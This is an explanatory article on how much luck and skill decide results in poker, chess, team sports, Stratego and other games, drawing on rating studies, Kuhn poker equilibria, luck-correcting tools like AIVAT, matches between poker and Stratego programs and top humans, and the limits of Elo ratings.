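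The last column gives the number of matches needed for the better player to have more than a 75 percent chance of winning most of them. The calculation ignores draws, but about 28 percent of the chess games were drawn, judging by the forecasting errors that Duersch and colleagues report. At that rate, the better player would be ahead on points after three games about 77 percent of the time, so the number for chess is still three.

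Heidelberg University's press release *Skat and Poker* (2020) says that after about a hundred matches the better poker player is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more of them. That wording understates the result, which is a 75 percent chance of being ahead, three times her opponent's.

### Chess with three games in four replaced

Duersch and colleagues also replaced more and more chess results with coin flips until the spread of ratings matched poker's. They had to replace about 75 percent of the games. In their simulated game, where the better player otherwise always wins, it took about 85 percent.

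These figures mean that poker players' ratings are bunched as closely as chess players' would be if a coin decided three chess games in four. In poker itself, the cards and the players' decisions both affect every match, and a large enough advantage in decisions might overcome most bad cards. In the coin-flip model, no player, however good, can have an expected score above 0.625, but the poker data don't show that any such limit exists.

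The fitted ratings don't establish whether poker resembles the chess hybrid. They predict that a poker player at the 99th percentile would beat one at the 1st percentile in 66.9 percent of matches, which is above the hybrid's limit of 62.5 percent. But Elo's formula also exceeds the known limit in 50%-chess, where it predicts 79.4 percent for the same pairing even though nobody can score more than 75 percent. Building the coin flips into the formula lowered that prediction to 72.4 percent. The figure for a player one standard deviation better hardly changed, rising from 56.4 to 56.7 percent, so the formula goes wrong mainly when the gap in skill is large.

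Poker's narrow spread also doesn't mean the game is simple. *Ludometrics* (2018) treats luck and skill as separate quantities, so that tic-tac-toe has little of either, chess has a lot of skill and little luck, and poker has a lot of both. A poker player who has mastered when to bluff and how to vary bets at random will still often lose to one who hasn't.

Duersch and colleagues used each player's average past score to predict the next result, and found that skill affected results in every game they tested this way. In chess, a player whose past average was ten percentage points higher scored about 4.4 points higher in the next game. In two-player poker the difference was 1.8 points, which is small but far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size.

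### The players in the sample

Duersch and colleagues warn that their results depend on who is playing. If all chess players were equally good, their ratings would all be close to zero and the method would class chess as a game of chance. The spread of ratings would also be too narrow if strong players never met weak ones, since the best weak players would then be rated as highly as the best strong ones. Go may rank above chess in the table partly because of such differences, as the Go games come from a public website and the chess games from a database of recorded tournament play.

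The poker figure depends heavily on which players are included. The better player needs 1,471 matches when the sample includes everyone, 105 when it is limited to people who played at least 25 matches, and 59 when it is limited to those who played at least 100. Most people in the full sample played only a few matches, so their ratings barely moved from zero. The 1,471 figure therefore reflects both the luck in poker and how poorly the ratings measure the skill of occasional players.

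The format matters too. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, applied the same method to faster two-player tournaments. Each player starts with 500 chips instead of 1,500, but the compulsory bets stay the same size, so the chips run out sooner and the match takes fewer hands. Players also have less time for each decision.

In these fast tournaments, a player at the 99th percentile was expected to beat one at the 1st percentile only 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent at the normal speed. To have a 75 percent chance of being ahead, the top player would need 59 fast matches but only five normal ones. Both numbers are lower than the 105 above because these two players are further apart in skill.

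Lambrecht found slightly less spread among fast tournaments with a $60 entry fee than among those with a $3.50 fee. He suggests that people who play for more money tend to be more experienced and closer to each other in skill. If so, the cards matter more in the $60 tournaments, though the rules are the same.

*ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) criticises the Heidelberg study for using a small sample of Skat games and ignoring the cards each player was dealt. A rating that took the deal into account could give credit for good play with bad cards, and would probably need fewer games to measure skill. But it wouldn't change how often the better player wins, because the cards would still affect the result.

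Skat also shows how much the balance of luck and skill depends on the number of deals in a match. German courts treat it as a game of skill when a tournament lasts at least 36 deals. Matches on the gaming website lasted between three and twelve deals. Longer matches would almost certainly have produced a wider spread of ratings.

### How professionals make a living

Some people play poker for a living even though luck matters so much in it. Duersch and colleagues, one of whom paid for his studies by playing poker, give two reasons. Professionals play a huge number of matches, often several at once, so a small advantage in each adds up. They also look for weak opponents.

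Their data support the second reason. The average rating gap between opponents was 1.32 standard deviations in poker and 0.66 in chess. Chess tournaments usually pair players with similar scores, and chess players often want a worthy opponent. Poker professionals want the worst opponents available, and can find them with software that tracks other people's results. In many contests outside games, the stronger side can't choose its opponents this way.

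### Adding up the hands

Repetition helps the better player because her advantage grows faster than her luck does. If she wins an average of m per round and her results have a standard deviation of s, then after n independent rounds her average total is m × n, and the standard deviation of the total is s × √n. Her chance of being ahead depends on the ratio of the two:

(m/s) × √n

If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, she is ahead half the time when the ratio is 0, 84 percent of the time when it is 1, and about 98 percent of the time when it is 2.

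Poker players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. A player might win 5 big blinds per 100 hands on average, with a standard deviation of 90 big blinds per 100 hands. Each round in the formula is then a block of 100 hands.

| Hands played | Average winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
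| 100 | 5 | 90 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 285 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,846 | 96% |

She needs about 14,700 hands to have a 75 percent chance of being ahead, and about 88,000 for a 95 percent chance. If her advantage were half as large, she would need four times as many hands for the same chances.

These invented figures are realistic for a good online player. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) studied a year of online poker from October 2009, using 456 million records, each covering one player in one hand. It ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months. In the next six months, the top tenth won 5 to 6 big blinds per 100 hands, depending on the ranking method. The paper's simulations imply a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds per 100 hands.

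Those winnings leave out the commission that the website takes from the pots. It cost the average player about 1.8 big blinds per 100 hands at the $10 tables (where the big blind was $10), 5.1 at the $2 tables and 9.4 at the 25-cent tables. If our player paid the average commission at the 25-cent tables, she would lose about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, and her chance of being ahead after 100,000 hands would fall from 96 percent to 6 percent. Playing more hands would then make her more likely to be behind, because she would be losing on average. In practice the loss would be smaller, since websites refund part of the commission to regular players, and careful players put less money into pots.

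She also has to be able to keep playing. Even without commission, a player with a positive average can lose all her money during a long run of bad cards. If she starts with B big blinds and never adds to them, her chance of eventually losing everything is approximately

exp(−2mB/s²)

With m = 5 and s = 90, the chance of going broke is 29 percent for a player who starts with 1,000 big blinds and 2.5 percent for one who starts with 3,000. A player who starts with 100 will go broke about 88 percent of the time, even though she wins money on average. The 96 percent in the table is for a player who can always afford the next hand.

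### When skill outweighs luck

Potter van Loon and colleagues asked how many hands of poker it takes for skill to matter more than luck. They applied the same mixture of skill and coin flips to whole sessions. When skill and luck each decide half the sessions, the better player is ahead in 75 percent of them, so the researchers took 75 percent as the point at which skill begins to dominate. Duersch and colleagues used the same threshold to count how many matches it takes for skill to dominate.

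The study identified the best and worst 1 percent of players by their results in the first six months. It then drew random hands that each group had played in the next six months and compared the totals, repeating this 25,000 times for each sample size. If it had ranked and compared players on the same hands, those who were merely lucky would have counted as skilled, and the comparison would have seemed to confirm it.

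The better group was behind 43 percent of the time after 100 hands, 29 percent after 1,000 and 4 percent after 10,000. It reached the 75 percent threshold after 1,471 hands, or about 19 to 25 hours of play at one table. (Coincidentally, the better player also needed 1,471 matches when the Heidelberg researchers included everyone.) When the groups were the best and worst tenths instead, the better group needed 6,512 hands.

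The invented player needed 14,700 hands to reach the same threshold, ten times as many as the best 1 percent. She was trying to finish with a profit, while the best 1 percent were compared with the worst 1 percent, who trailed them by an average of 21 big blinds per 100 hands. That gap is about four times her average profit, which would cut the number of hands needed by a factor of about 18. But the comparison also involves the luck of two players, which doubles the number.

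Potter van Loon and colleagues think the threshold would be lower if the two groups had played each other, because most of these hands were against other people. They acknowledge that their simulations treat hands as independent, so the true threshold could be higher if bad results come in runs, for instance because a losing player becomes reckless.

One study concludes that poker is mostly chance and the other that skill dominates, but they could both be right about the same players because they measure different things. The Heidelberg study measures how far apart the ratings of typical players are when one short tournament counts as a match. The other measures how long it takes the best players to finish ahead of the worst.

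The ratio of skill to luck also grows with the square root of the number of rounds in contests without cards or dice. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) is about tournaments in which people assign probabilities to future events. A forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percent off has a 16 percent chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2 percent chance over 400. Quadrupling the number of questions doubles the ratio from 1 to 2.

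### How often the better team wins

In team sports, a bounce or a refereeing decision can settle a close match. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) compared the four major North American leagues using bookmakers' odds for about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016. Because the odds had matched actual results well, the study used them to estimate each team's strength from week to week. It then simulated games between random pairs of teams on neutral ground, defining the better team as the one more likely to win.

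The first column of figures in the table is their median result. The second is the better team's chance of winning a best-of-seven series if that probability stays the same in every game. The last is their standard deviation of team strength, converted to Elo points.

| League | Better team wins one game | Better team wins best of seven | Spread of team strength (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 67% | 83% | 115 |
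| American football (NFL) | 64% | 78% | 97 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 57% | 65% | 43 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 56% | 63% | 32 |

By this measure, baseball teams are almost as close in strength as poker players, though the two studies estimated strength differently. The better team had more than a 75 percent chance of winning in about 27 percent of the simulated basketball games, but in hardly any of the baseball or hockey games.

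A baseball team with a 56 percent chance of winning each game would need a series of about 63 games to match the basketball team's 83 percent. Lopez and colleagues got a similar answer by simulating whole play-off tournaments. In a 16-team tournament, baseball would need about 75 games in each series for the better teams to advance as reliably as they do in the NBA.

These figures can't separate luck from closely matched teams. A baseball game might be close to a coin flip because the ball bounces unpredictably, or because all 30 teams have excellent players and none is much better than the rest. A major-league team would presumably beat a school team far more than 56 percent of the time, even though the rules and the unpredictable bounces would be the same. The poker ratings have the same ambiguity.

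A long season doesn't guarantee that the best team finishes first. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest baseball team ends the season with the best record only 31 percent of the time, even though each team plays 162 games. Upsets are less common in American football, so the figure there is 30 percent even though each team played only 16 games. The strongest team has to finish ahead of every other team, including several that are nearly as good, which is much harder than finishing ahead of one typical opponent.

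## Hidden information in poker and Stratego

A poker hand is hard to predict partly because of the luck of the cards and partly because each player holds cards that the other can't see, so both have to guess. A game can have either chance or hidden information without the other.

| | Both players see everything | Each player hides something |
|---|---|---|
| No dice or shuffled cards | chess | Stratego |
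| Dice or shuffled cards | backgammon | poker |

Backgammon players roll dice, but both see the whole board. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, then the players take turns moving them. They can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them, and the higher rank usually wins. A player wins the game by capturing the enemy's Flag. Stratego has no dice, so a strong player's bad luck consists of wrong guesses about the hidden pieces.

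Poker combines chance with hidden information, so the Heidelberg study's measurements of luck can't separate their effects. Stratego is a better test of the effect of hidden information alone.

### Kuhn's three-card poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means betting nothing. If she checks, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet either calls, by adding a chip, or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

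Most decisions are easy. A player with the king calls any bet, and a player with the jack folds to any bet. Betting with the queen is pointless, because the jack will fold and the king will call. For simplicity, this example assumes that the first player always checks at the start, which doesn't reduce her expected winnings in this game. The only difficult decisions are whether the second player should bluff with a jack and whether the first player should call with a queen.

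If the second player never bluffs, his bet always means a king, so the first player folds every queen and the game is even. If he bluffs with every jack, she calls with every queen and wins an average of one-sixth of a chip per hand.

The right frequency lies between these extremes. When he bets, the pot holds three chips and she must add one to call, so calling with the queen breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff. When she has the queen, he is equally likely to have the king or the jack. He always bets the king, so he should bet the jack one time in three. A quarter of his bets are then bluffs, and she does equally well by calling or folding.

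Her calling frequency follows from his choice with the jack. Checking with a jack always loses him one chip. If he bluffs, half the time she has the king and he loses two chips. The other half she has the queen, and he loses two chips if she calls and wins one if she folds. If she calls with probability c, his average result from bluffing is

½ × (−2) + ½ × [(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−2)] = −½ − 3c/2

which equals −1 when c is one-third. She should therefore call with a third of her queens. If she called less often, he would gain by bluffing every time, and if she called more often he would gain by never bluffing.

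| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | both check | +1 |
| King | Jack | he bluffs a third of the time and she calls | +4/3 |
| Queen | King | he bets and she calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | he bluffs a third of the time and she calls a third of those bluffs | +2/3 |
| Jack | King | he bets and she folds | −1 |
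| Jack | Queen | both check | −1 |

The six deals are equally likely and their results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. She can also bluff with some of her jacks, if she bets her kings three times as often as her jacks and calls with more of her queens, but she still loses 1/18 on average because she has to act first.

Neither player can use a fixed rule for the difficult decisions, because an opponent who worked it out could exploit it. A chess player with a perfect strategy could publish it before the game and lose nothing, but a poker player can safely publish only the frequencies, not the individual choices. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm also write that, in the full game, a competitive player has to bluff but bluffing all the time is a bad strategy, so the value of an action depends on how often the player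 takes it.

### Equilibrium play and exploitative play

The frequencies above form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. Kuhn's game is zero-sum, since one player wins what the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value on average, whatever the opponent does. A second player who uses these frequencies therefore averages at least 1/18 of a chip per hand in the long run.

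The guarantee doesn't cover any particular hand. When both players use the frequencies above, the second player loses 46 percent of the hands.

An equilibrium strategy also doesn't try to win as much as possible from a weak opponent. Suppose the first player handles her queens badly, either always folding them to a bet or always calling. The next table gives the second player's average winnings per hand for three ways of playing the jack.

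| Second player's use of the jack | She always folds the queen | She always calls with the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | +1/6 |
| Bluffs a third of the time | +1/18 | +1/18 |
| Always bluffs | +1/6 | −1/6 |

Exploitative play means choosing the best response to an opponent's habits. Against a player who always folds the queen, constant bluffing wins three times as much as the equilibrium strategy. By the bell-curve formula used for poker winnings, it cuts the number of hands needed for a 75 percent chance of being ahead from about 170 to about 25. But if the opponent notices and starts calling, the bluffer loses 1/6 of a chip per hand, while the equilibrium player still wins 1/18.

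A forecaster needs to know whether the favourite is using an equilibrium or an exploitative strategy, because either can be considered the stronger one. Equilibrium play is safer against an unknown opponent, but an exploitative player who has read his opponent correctly is more likely to be ahead after a short match.

In some games, equilibrium play wins nothing on average, even against a weak opponent. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who chooses evenly at random only ties, on average, with one who almost always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit because opponents can make outright mistakes. If the first player in Kuhn's game always called with the jack, the second player's average winnings would rise from 1/18 to 4/18 with no change in strategy. In a game as large as Texas hold'em, even professionals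 make many mistakes of this kind.

In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta came very close to an equilibrium for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a real form of poker in which all bets have fixed sizes. The best possible counter-strategy could win only about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands from their program, Cepheus. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so the game is vastly bigger and programs can only approximate an equilibrium.

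### Matches between programs and professionals

Poker researchers usually measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Ten of these units equal one big blind per 100 hands, the unit used for online players above. A player who folds every hand of two-player hold'em loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands, and professionals consider winning 5 a sizeable advantage.

| Program and year of match | Hands | Opponents | Program's result (big blinds per 100 hands) |
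|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | a team of professionals | −9.1 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | 33 professionals, one at a time | +49.2 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | four specialists, one at a time | +14.7 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 10,000 | professionals, five at a time | +4.8 |

Claudico lost to the professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but their lead could have been luck. Moravčík and colleagues note that 80,000 hands may not be enough to separate players of considerably different skill. If the hands varied as much as in the two later two-player matches, the 95 percent margin of error was between 10 and 16 big blinds per 100 hands.

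DeepStack's builders recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks, but only 11 finished. The top three finishers won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so most of the others had little incentive to play well. Brown and Sandholm also note that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. DeepStack's win rate of 49 big blinds per 100 hands therefore doesn't show that it was stronger than Libratus, which won 14.7 against tougher opponents.

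Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou for 20 days in January 2017. The four shared $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on their individual results. Libratus beat each of the four, and Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002, treating the hands as independent. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. With a big blind of $100, that matches the published rate of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

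Libratus mostly avoided exploitative play, because a player who tries to exploit an opponent becomes open to exploitation in return. The professionals searched for weaknesses in its strategy, and their bets helped it fix them. Each night it picked some of the bet sizes they had used most that day, choosing ones its strategy handled only approximately, and computed better replies.

Pluribus played six-player hold'em, where the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds. In one family of equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker, for example, the second player can change how often he takes one action and shift winnings from one opponent to the other without changing his own average. A player can therefore follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose more than expected because of what another player does. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* bases its claim that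 Pluribus is stronger than top professionals on the program's results.

Those results came from two experiments. In one, according to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals drawn five at a time from a group of 13. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* puts the group in the first experiment at 15, perhaps because it counts Elias and Ferguson. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports a win rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, which would come to 480 over the 10,000 hands against five professionals. If results in that match varied as much as a typical online player's, luck alone would give the total a standard deviation of about 900 big blinds, so the researchers needed a way to remove some of the luck.

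### Removing luck from the measurement

*AIVAT* (2016) introduced the "action-informed value assessment tool". It estimates how much of a result came from luck and subtracts that amount.

One is to correct for each random event. When the dealer turns over a card, AIVAT compares an estimate of what the player's position is now worth with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. It does the same for the program's own random choices. If the program bluffs 20 percent of the time in some position and one bluff succeeds, part of that gain was luck. AIVAT can't correct a human's choices this way because nobody knows the human's probabilities.

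The other idea is that the human can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if the program had held different ones. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the hands the program could have held at that point, weighted by how likely the program was to play each one that way.

Kuhn's game illustrates the correction for the deal. Suppose the first player gets the king and the second the queen. Both check and she wins one chip. That deal is worth +1 to her and the average deal is worth −1/18, so she gained 19/18 of a chip by luck. Subtracting this from her win leaves −1/18, the value of the game. If she gets the jack against a king and folds, she loses one chip, but the corrected result is still −1/18. If she calls with the jack, she loses two chips and the corrected result is −19/18, which includes the extra chip she lost by calling.

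The corrections average out to zero, so AIVAT doesn't favour either side even if its estimates of each position are poor, though it then removes less of the luck. In the original tests AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same certainty. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar cut of 68 percent when a small program played itself. Moravčík and colleagues report that DeepStack's better estimates reduced the standard deviation by 85 percent, so one corrected hand gives as much certainty as about 44 uncorrected ones. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) contrasts this with the Libratus match, in which four professionals played from morning to evening for 20 days.

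The correction lowered DeepStack's overall win rate only slightly, from 49.2 to 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands, but cut the margin of error from 22 to 4. Individual results changed much more. Martin Sturc finished his 3,000 hands about 1,500 big blinds ahead of DeepStack. After the correction, DeepStack was ahead of him by 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 12. Three of the 11 professionals who finished were ahead in chips, but none was ahead after the correction.

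AIVAT helps establish who is stronger but does not change who wins the chips. In a one-off contest, the raw result is what counts, and the better player can still lose.

### Poker programs in 2025 and 2026

The strongest poker programs still work by approximating an equilibrium. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial program GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 4.1. The figures come from the company that sells GTO Wizard AI, but outsiders can partly check them because the company lets other people's programs play against it and uses AIVAT to correct the results for luck.

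General-purpose language models are weaker at poker. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added it to their public Game Arena in February 2026 because real decisions, unlike those in chess, rarely come with perfect information (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). In a five-day tournament of nine chatbots, OpenAI's o3 finished first, and most models struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic (TechRadar, *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*).

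Luck has a large effect on such rankings. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play each other for 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. Based on the same typical online figure, even a model that played every hand would have a standard deviation of about 6 big blinds per 100 hands in its win rate, which is as large as a very good human player's win rate.

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave language models a library of rules written by human experts, with software that picked out the rules relevant to each situation, and had the models play GTO Wizard. GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.7. The rules cut the models' losses by 49 to 61 percent, and all three did better than Slumbot had against the same opponent. Lin et al. (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained a model to reason better about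 the game, but its play remained inaccurate until they let it use an equilibrium-solving program.

### Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. A hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash was the first to play Stratego at a high human level. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it reached third place on the online platform Gravon. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepNash, quotes co-author Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, who expected the program to do very well at the World Championship.

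DeepNash did worse at the championship, where it won 19 games and lost 9 in a 2023 demonstration. Most of the highest-ranked players who faced it there beat it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why its Gravon record of 42 wins in 50 games overstated its strength. Most strong players had already left the site, and those who remained didn't know they were playing a program that never changed its strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

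Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, learned by playing about 160 million games against itself. It also learned to guess the identities of its opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples a thousand plausible arrangements of those pieces and plays each candidate move forward from them. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer earned a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, so he could keep using any weakness he found.

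Ataraxos owes some of its strength to guessing hidden pieces well. When Sokota and colleagues replaced what it had learned about hidden pieces with guesses suited to an opponent who plays at random, its rating fell from 2218 to 2148. A 70-point gap gives the stronger version an expected score of about 0.60, although the margins of error on the two ratings overlap slightly. Players who faced Ataraxos said that it seemed "preternaturally lucky" and always had the right piece in the right place. Stratego has no dice, so much of that apparent luck must have been skill at reading opponents and hiding its own pieces.

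### How much uncertainty hidden information leaves

The next table shows results from three games with hidden information. In Barrage Stratego, each side has only eight pieces. Generals.io is a fast online war game in which fog covers most of the map.

| Program | Opponents | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 | 85% |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | visitors to the 2025 World Championship | 38 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
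| Ataraxos, Barrage, without search | three of the top four players | 91 | 9 | 50 | 64% |
| Ataraxos, Barrage, with search | Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% |
| Generals.io program | the two strongest humans | 221 | 0 | 85 | 72% |

Ataraxos also won between 97 and 99 games out of 100 against each of five older Stratego programs. A much stronger player can therefore win all but a few percent of full Stratego games despite the hidden information, though the result is less certain than in chess.

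The doubt is larger against the best human. Ataraxos might be only moderately better than Niemeijer, or it might be much better and still lose some games because both sides have to gamble. Sokota and colleagues expected the second effect. They write that strong Stratego requires so much randomisation that competent players beat top players more often than in chess, and that this can shrink rating gaps, as coin flips did in the mixture model of luck. Twenty games are too few to tell which explanation is right. By a rough calculation, Ataraxos's true score against Niemeijer could be anywhere from 73 to 97 percent, and even that range is unreliable because Niemeijer adapted from game to game.

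Guesswork seems to matter more in shorter games. Niemeijer scored 15 percent against Ataraxos in full Stratego and 33 percent in Barrage, where a wrong guess about one piece out of eight does much more damage. Part of the difference may be that the Barrage program was less far ahead, and he had also played a version of it before. The program in the last row, from Straka, Lisý and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a public ladder but still lost more than a quarter of its games against the two best humans. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes one gamble players make in the fog, marching an army deep into enemy territory without knowing whether the enemy general is there.

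In the shortest games, hidden information can protect the weaker side completely. If one person hides a coin in either hand at random, even the most intelligent opponent finds it only half the time. Similarly, a player who has memorised the right frequencies for Kuhn's poker can't lose more on average, against any opponent, than the built-in disadvantage of their seat. This protection depends on the weaker side knowing how to randomise. Nobody knows the right frequencies for full Stratego, so a weaker player makes exploitable choices throughout the game, and a stronger one has many moves in which to profit from them.

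## Why a higher-rated player can lose to a particular opponent

Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Each wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so Elo's system gives all three the same rating and an expected score of 0.5 in every pairing. Yet anyone who knows their choices can predict the winner of every game.

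The order of the ratings also depends on who else is in the pool. If a second scissors player joins and everyone plays everyone equally often, the rock player averages two points from three games and the paper player averages one. Elo's formula then puts the rock player 183 points above the paper player and gives him an expected score of 0.74 in their games, even though the paper player wins all of them.

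### The transitive part and the cyclic part

Real games mix cycles with ordinary differences in strength. Suppose A scores 0.80 against B, B scores 0.80 against C, and C scores 0.67 against A. On the logistic curve, those scores correspond to rating gaps of 240, 240 and 120 points.

Averaging each player's gaps over the whole pool, with a gap of zero against oneself, separates the two effects. A gets (240 − 120 + 0)/3 = 40 points, B gets 0 and C gets −40. The differences between these averages are the transitive part of the results, and the rest is the cyclic part.

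| Pairing | Gap in the results | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 240 | 40 | 200 |
| B over C | 240 | 40 | 200 |
| C over A | 120 | −80 | 200 |

The cyclic part gives each player 200 points against one opponent and takes away 200 against the other, so it cancels out of everyone's average and no rating can reflect it. A forecaster using only the averages would expect A to score 0.61 against C, but A actually scores 0.33.

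### Misranking without a cycle

Elo's system can also put players in the wrong order when the game has no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show this with three players. The first beats both of the others narrowly, and the second beats the third heavily. With invented scores of 0.55 and 0.95, and equal numbers of games in each pairing, Elo's formula gives these forecasts:

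| Pairing | Real score | Elo's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| First v second | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| First v third | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Second v third | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The second player is rated 77 points above the first, even though the first beats her more often than not. She earns her rating by beating the third player heavily, and a rating based on total points doesn't show whether a player is good against everybody or only against some opponents. If the first player scores 0.55 against both opponents, the second gets the higher rating by scoring more than 0.65 against the third. This can't happen if the first player scores at least two-thirds against both.

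Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. Player i then beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)))

The stronger player is still the favourite, but by how much depends on both players' consistency as well as the gap in strength. A highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, strengths of 1, 0 and −1 with consistencies of 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduce all three results. This is weak evidence for the model, because it uses six numbers to fit three results. The real test is whether it predicts results it wasn't fitted to.

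Bertrand and colleagues ran this test by hiding a fifth of the pairings. They began with artificial games that mixed an Elo-style game with a purely cyclic one. The table shows typical errors in percentage points of win probability, converted from their squared errors.

| Artificial game | Elo | One pair of scores per player | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely Elo-style | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-quarters Elo-style | 10 | 10 | 3 |
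| Half and half | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| One-quarter Elo-style | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| Entirely cyclic | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the half-and-half game, one pair of scores hardly helps because it can describe either a ranking or a cycle but not both, while two pairs help a lot. In real games between computer programs, the new method also predicted the results of hidden pairings better than Elo on average, with the largest gains in heavily cyclic games such as Kuhn poker. Extra scores brought no improvement in Connect Four, and Bertrand and colleagues couldn't explain why.

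The study also examined games between people, covering 4.7 million Lichess chess games and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a computer war game. When the chess data was limited to pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted scores contained no cycle. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess data came only from strong players, so it is weak evidence about cycles among club players.

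### Getting the order right

A year later, Vadori and Savani (2024), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, showed that the strength-and-consistency method can also misorder players in a transitive game. Their own remedy keeps Elo's single rating but changes the results before fitting it. If x is a player's winning margin, meaning her win probability minus her opponent's, they replace it with

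tanh(βx) / β

where β is a positive constant. This squashes large margins much more than small ones, so a crushing win counts for little more than a narrow one. They prove that with a large enough β, the fitted ratings in a transitive game without ties always put the favourite of each pairing on top. They then reverse the transformation to get win probabilities.

In the three-player example, a β of 5 is enough to rank the first player highest again. The forecasts become 0.51 for the first player against the second, 0.61 for the first against the third and 0.58 for the second against the third. The order is now right, but the second player actually scores 0.95 against the third, so the forecast for that pairing is worse than Elo's.

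Vadori and Savani's full method therefore uses a neural network to learn a ranking, some cycles and the transformation together. They tested how often Elo and the new method picked the right favourite, using results from games among 50 to 100 programs. In Go on a 4×4 board, Elo was right 84 percent of the time and the new method 97 percent. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 81 and 96 percent. Across nine games, Elo's accuracy ranged from 71 to 93 percent and the new method's from 95 to 99 percent. The new method has many more adjustable parameters, so some advantage was to be expected.

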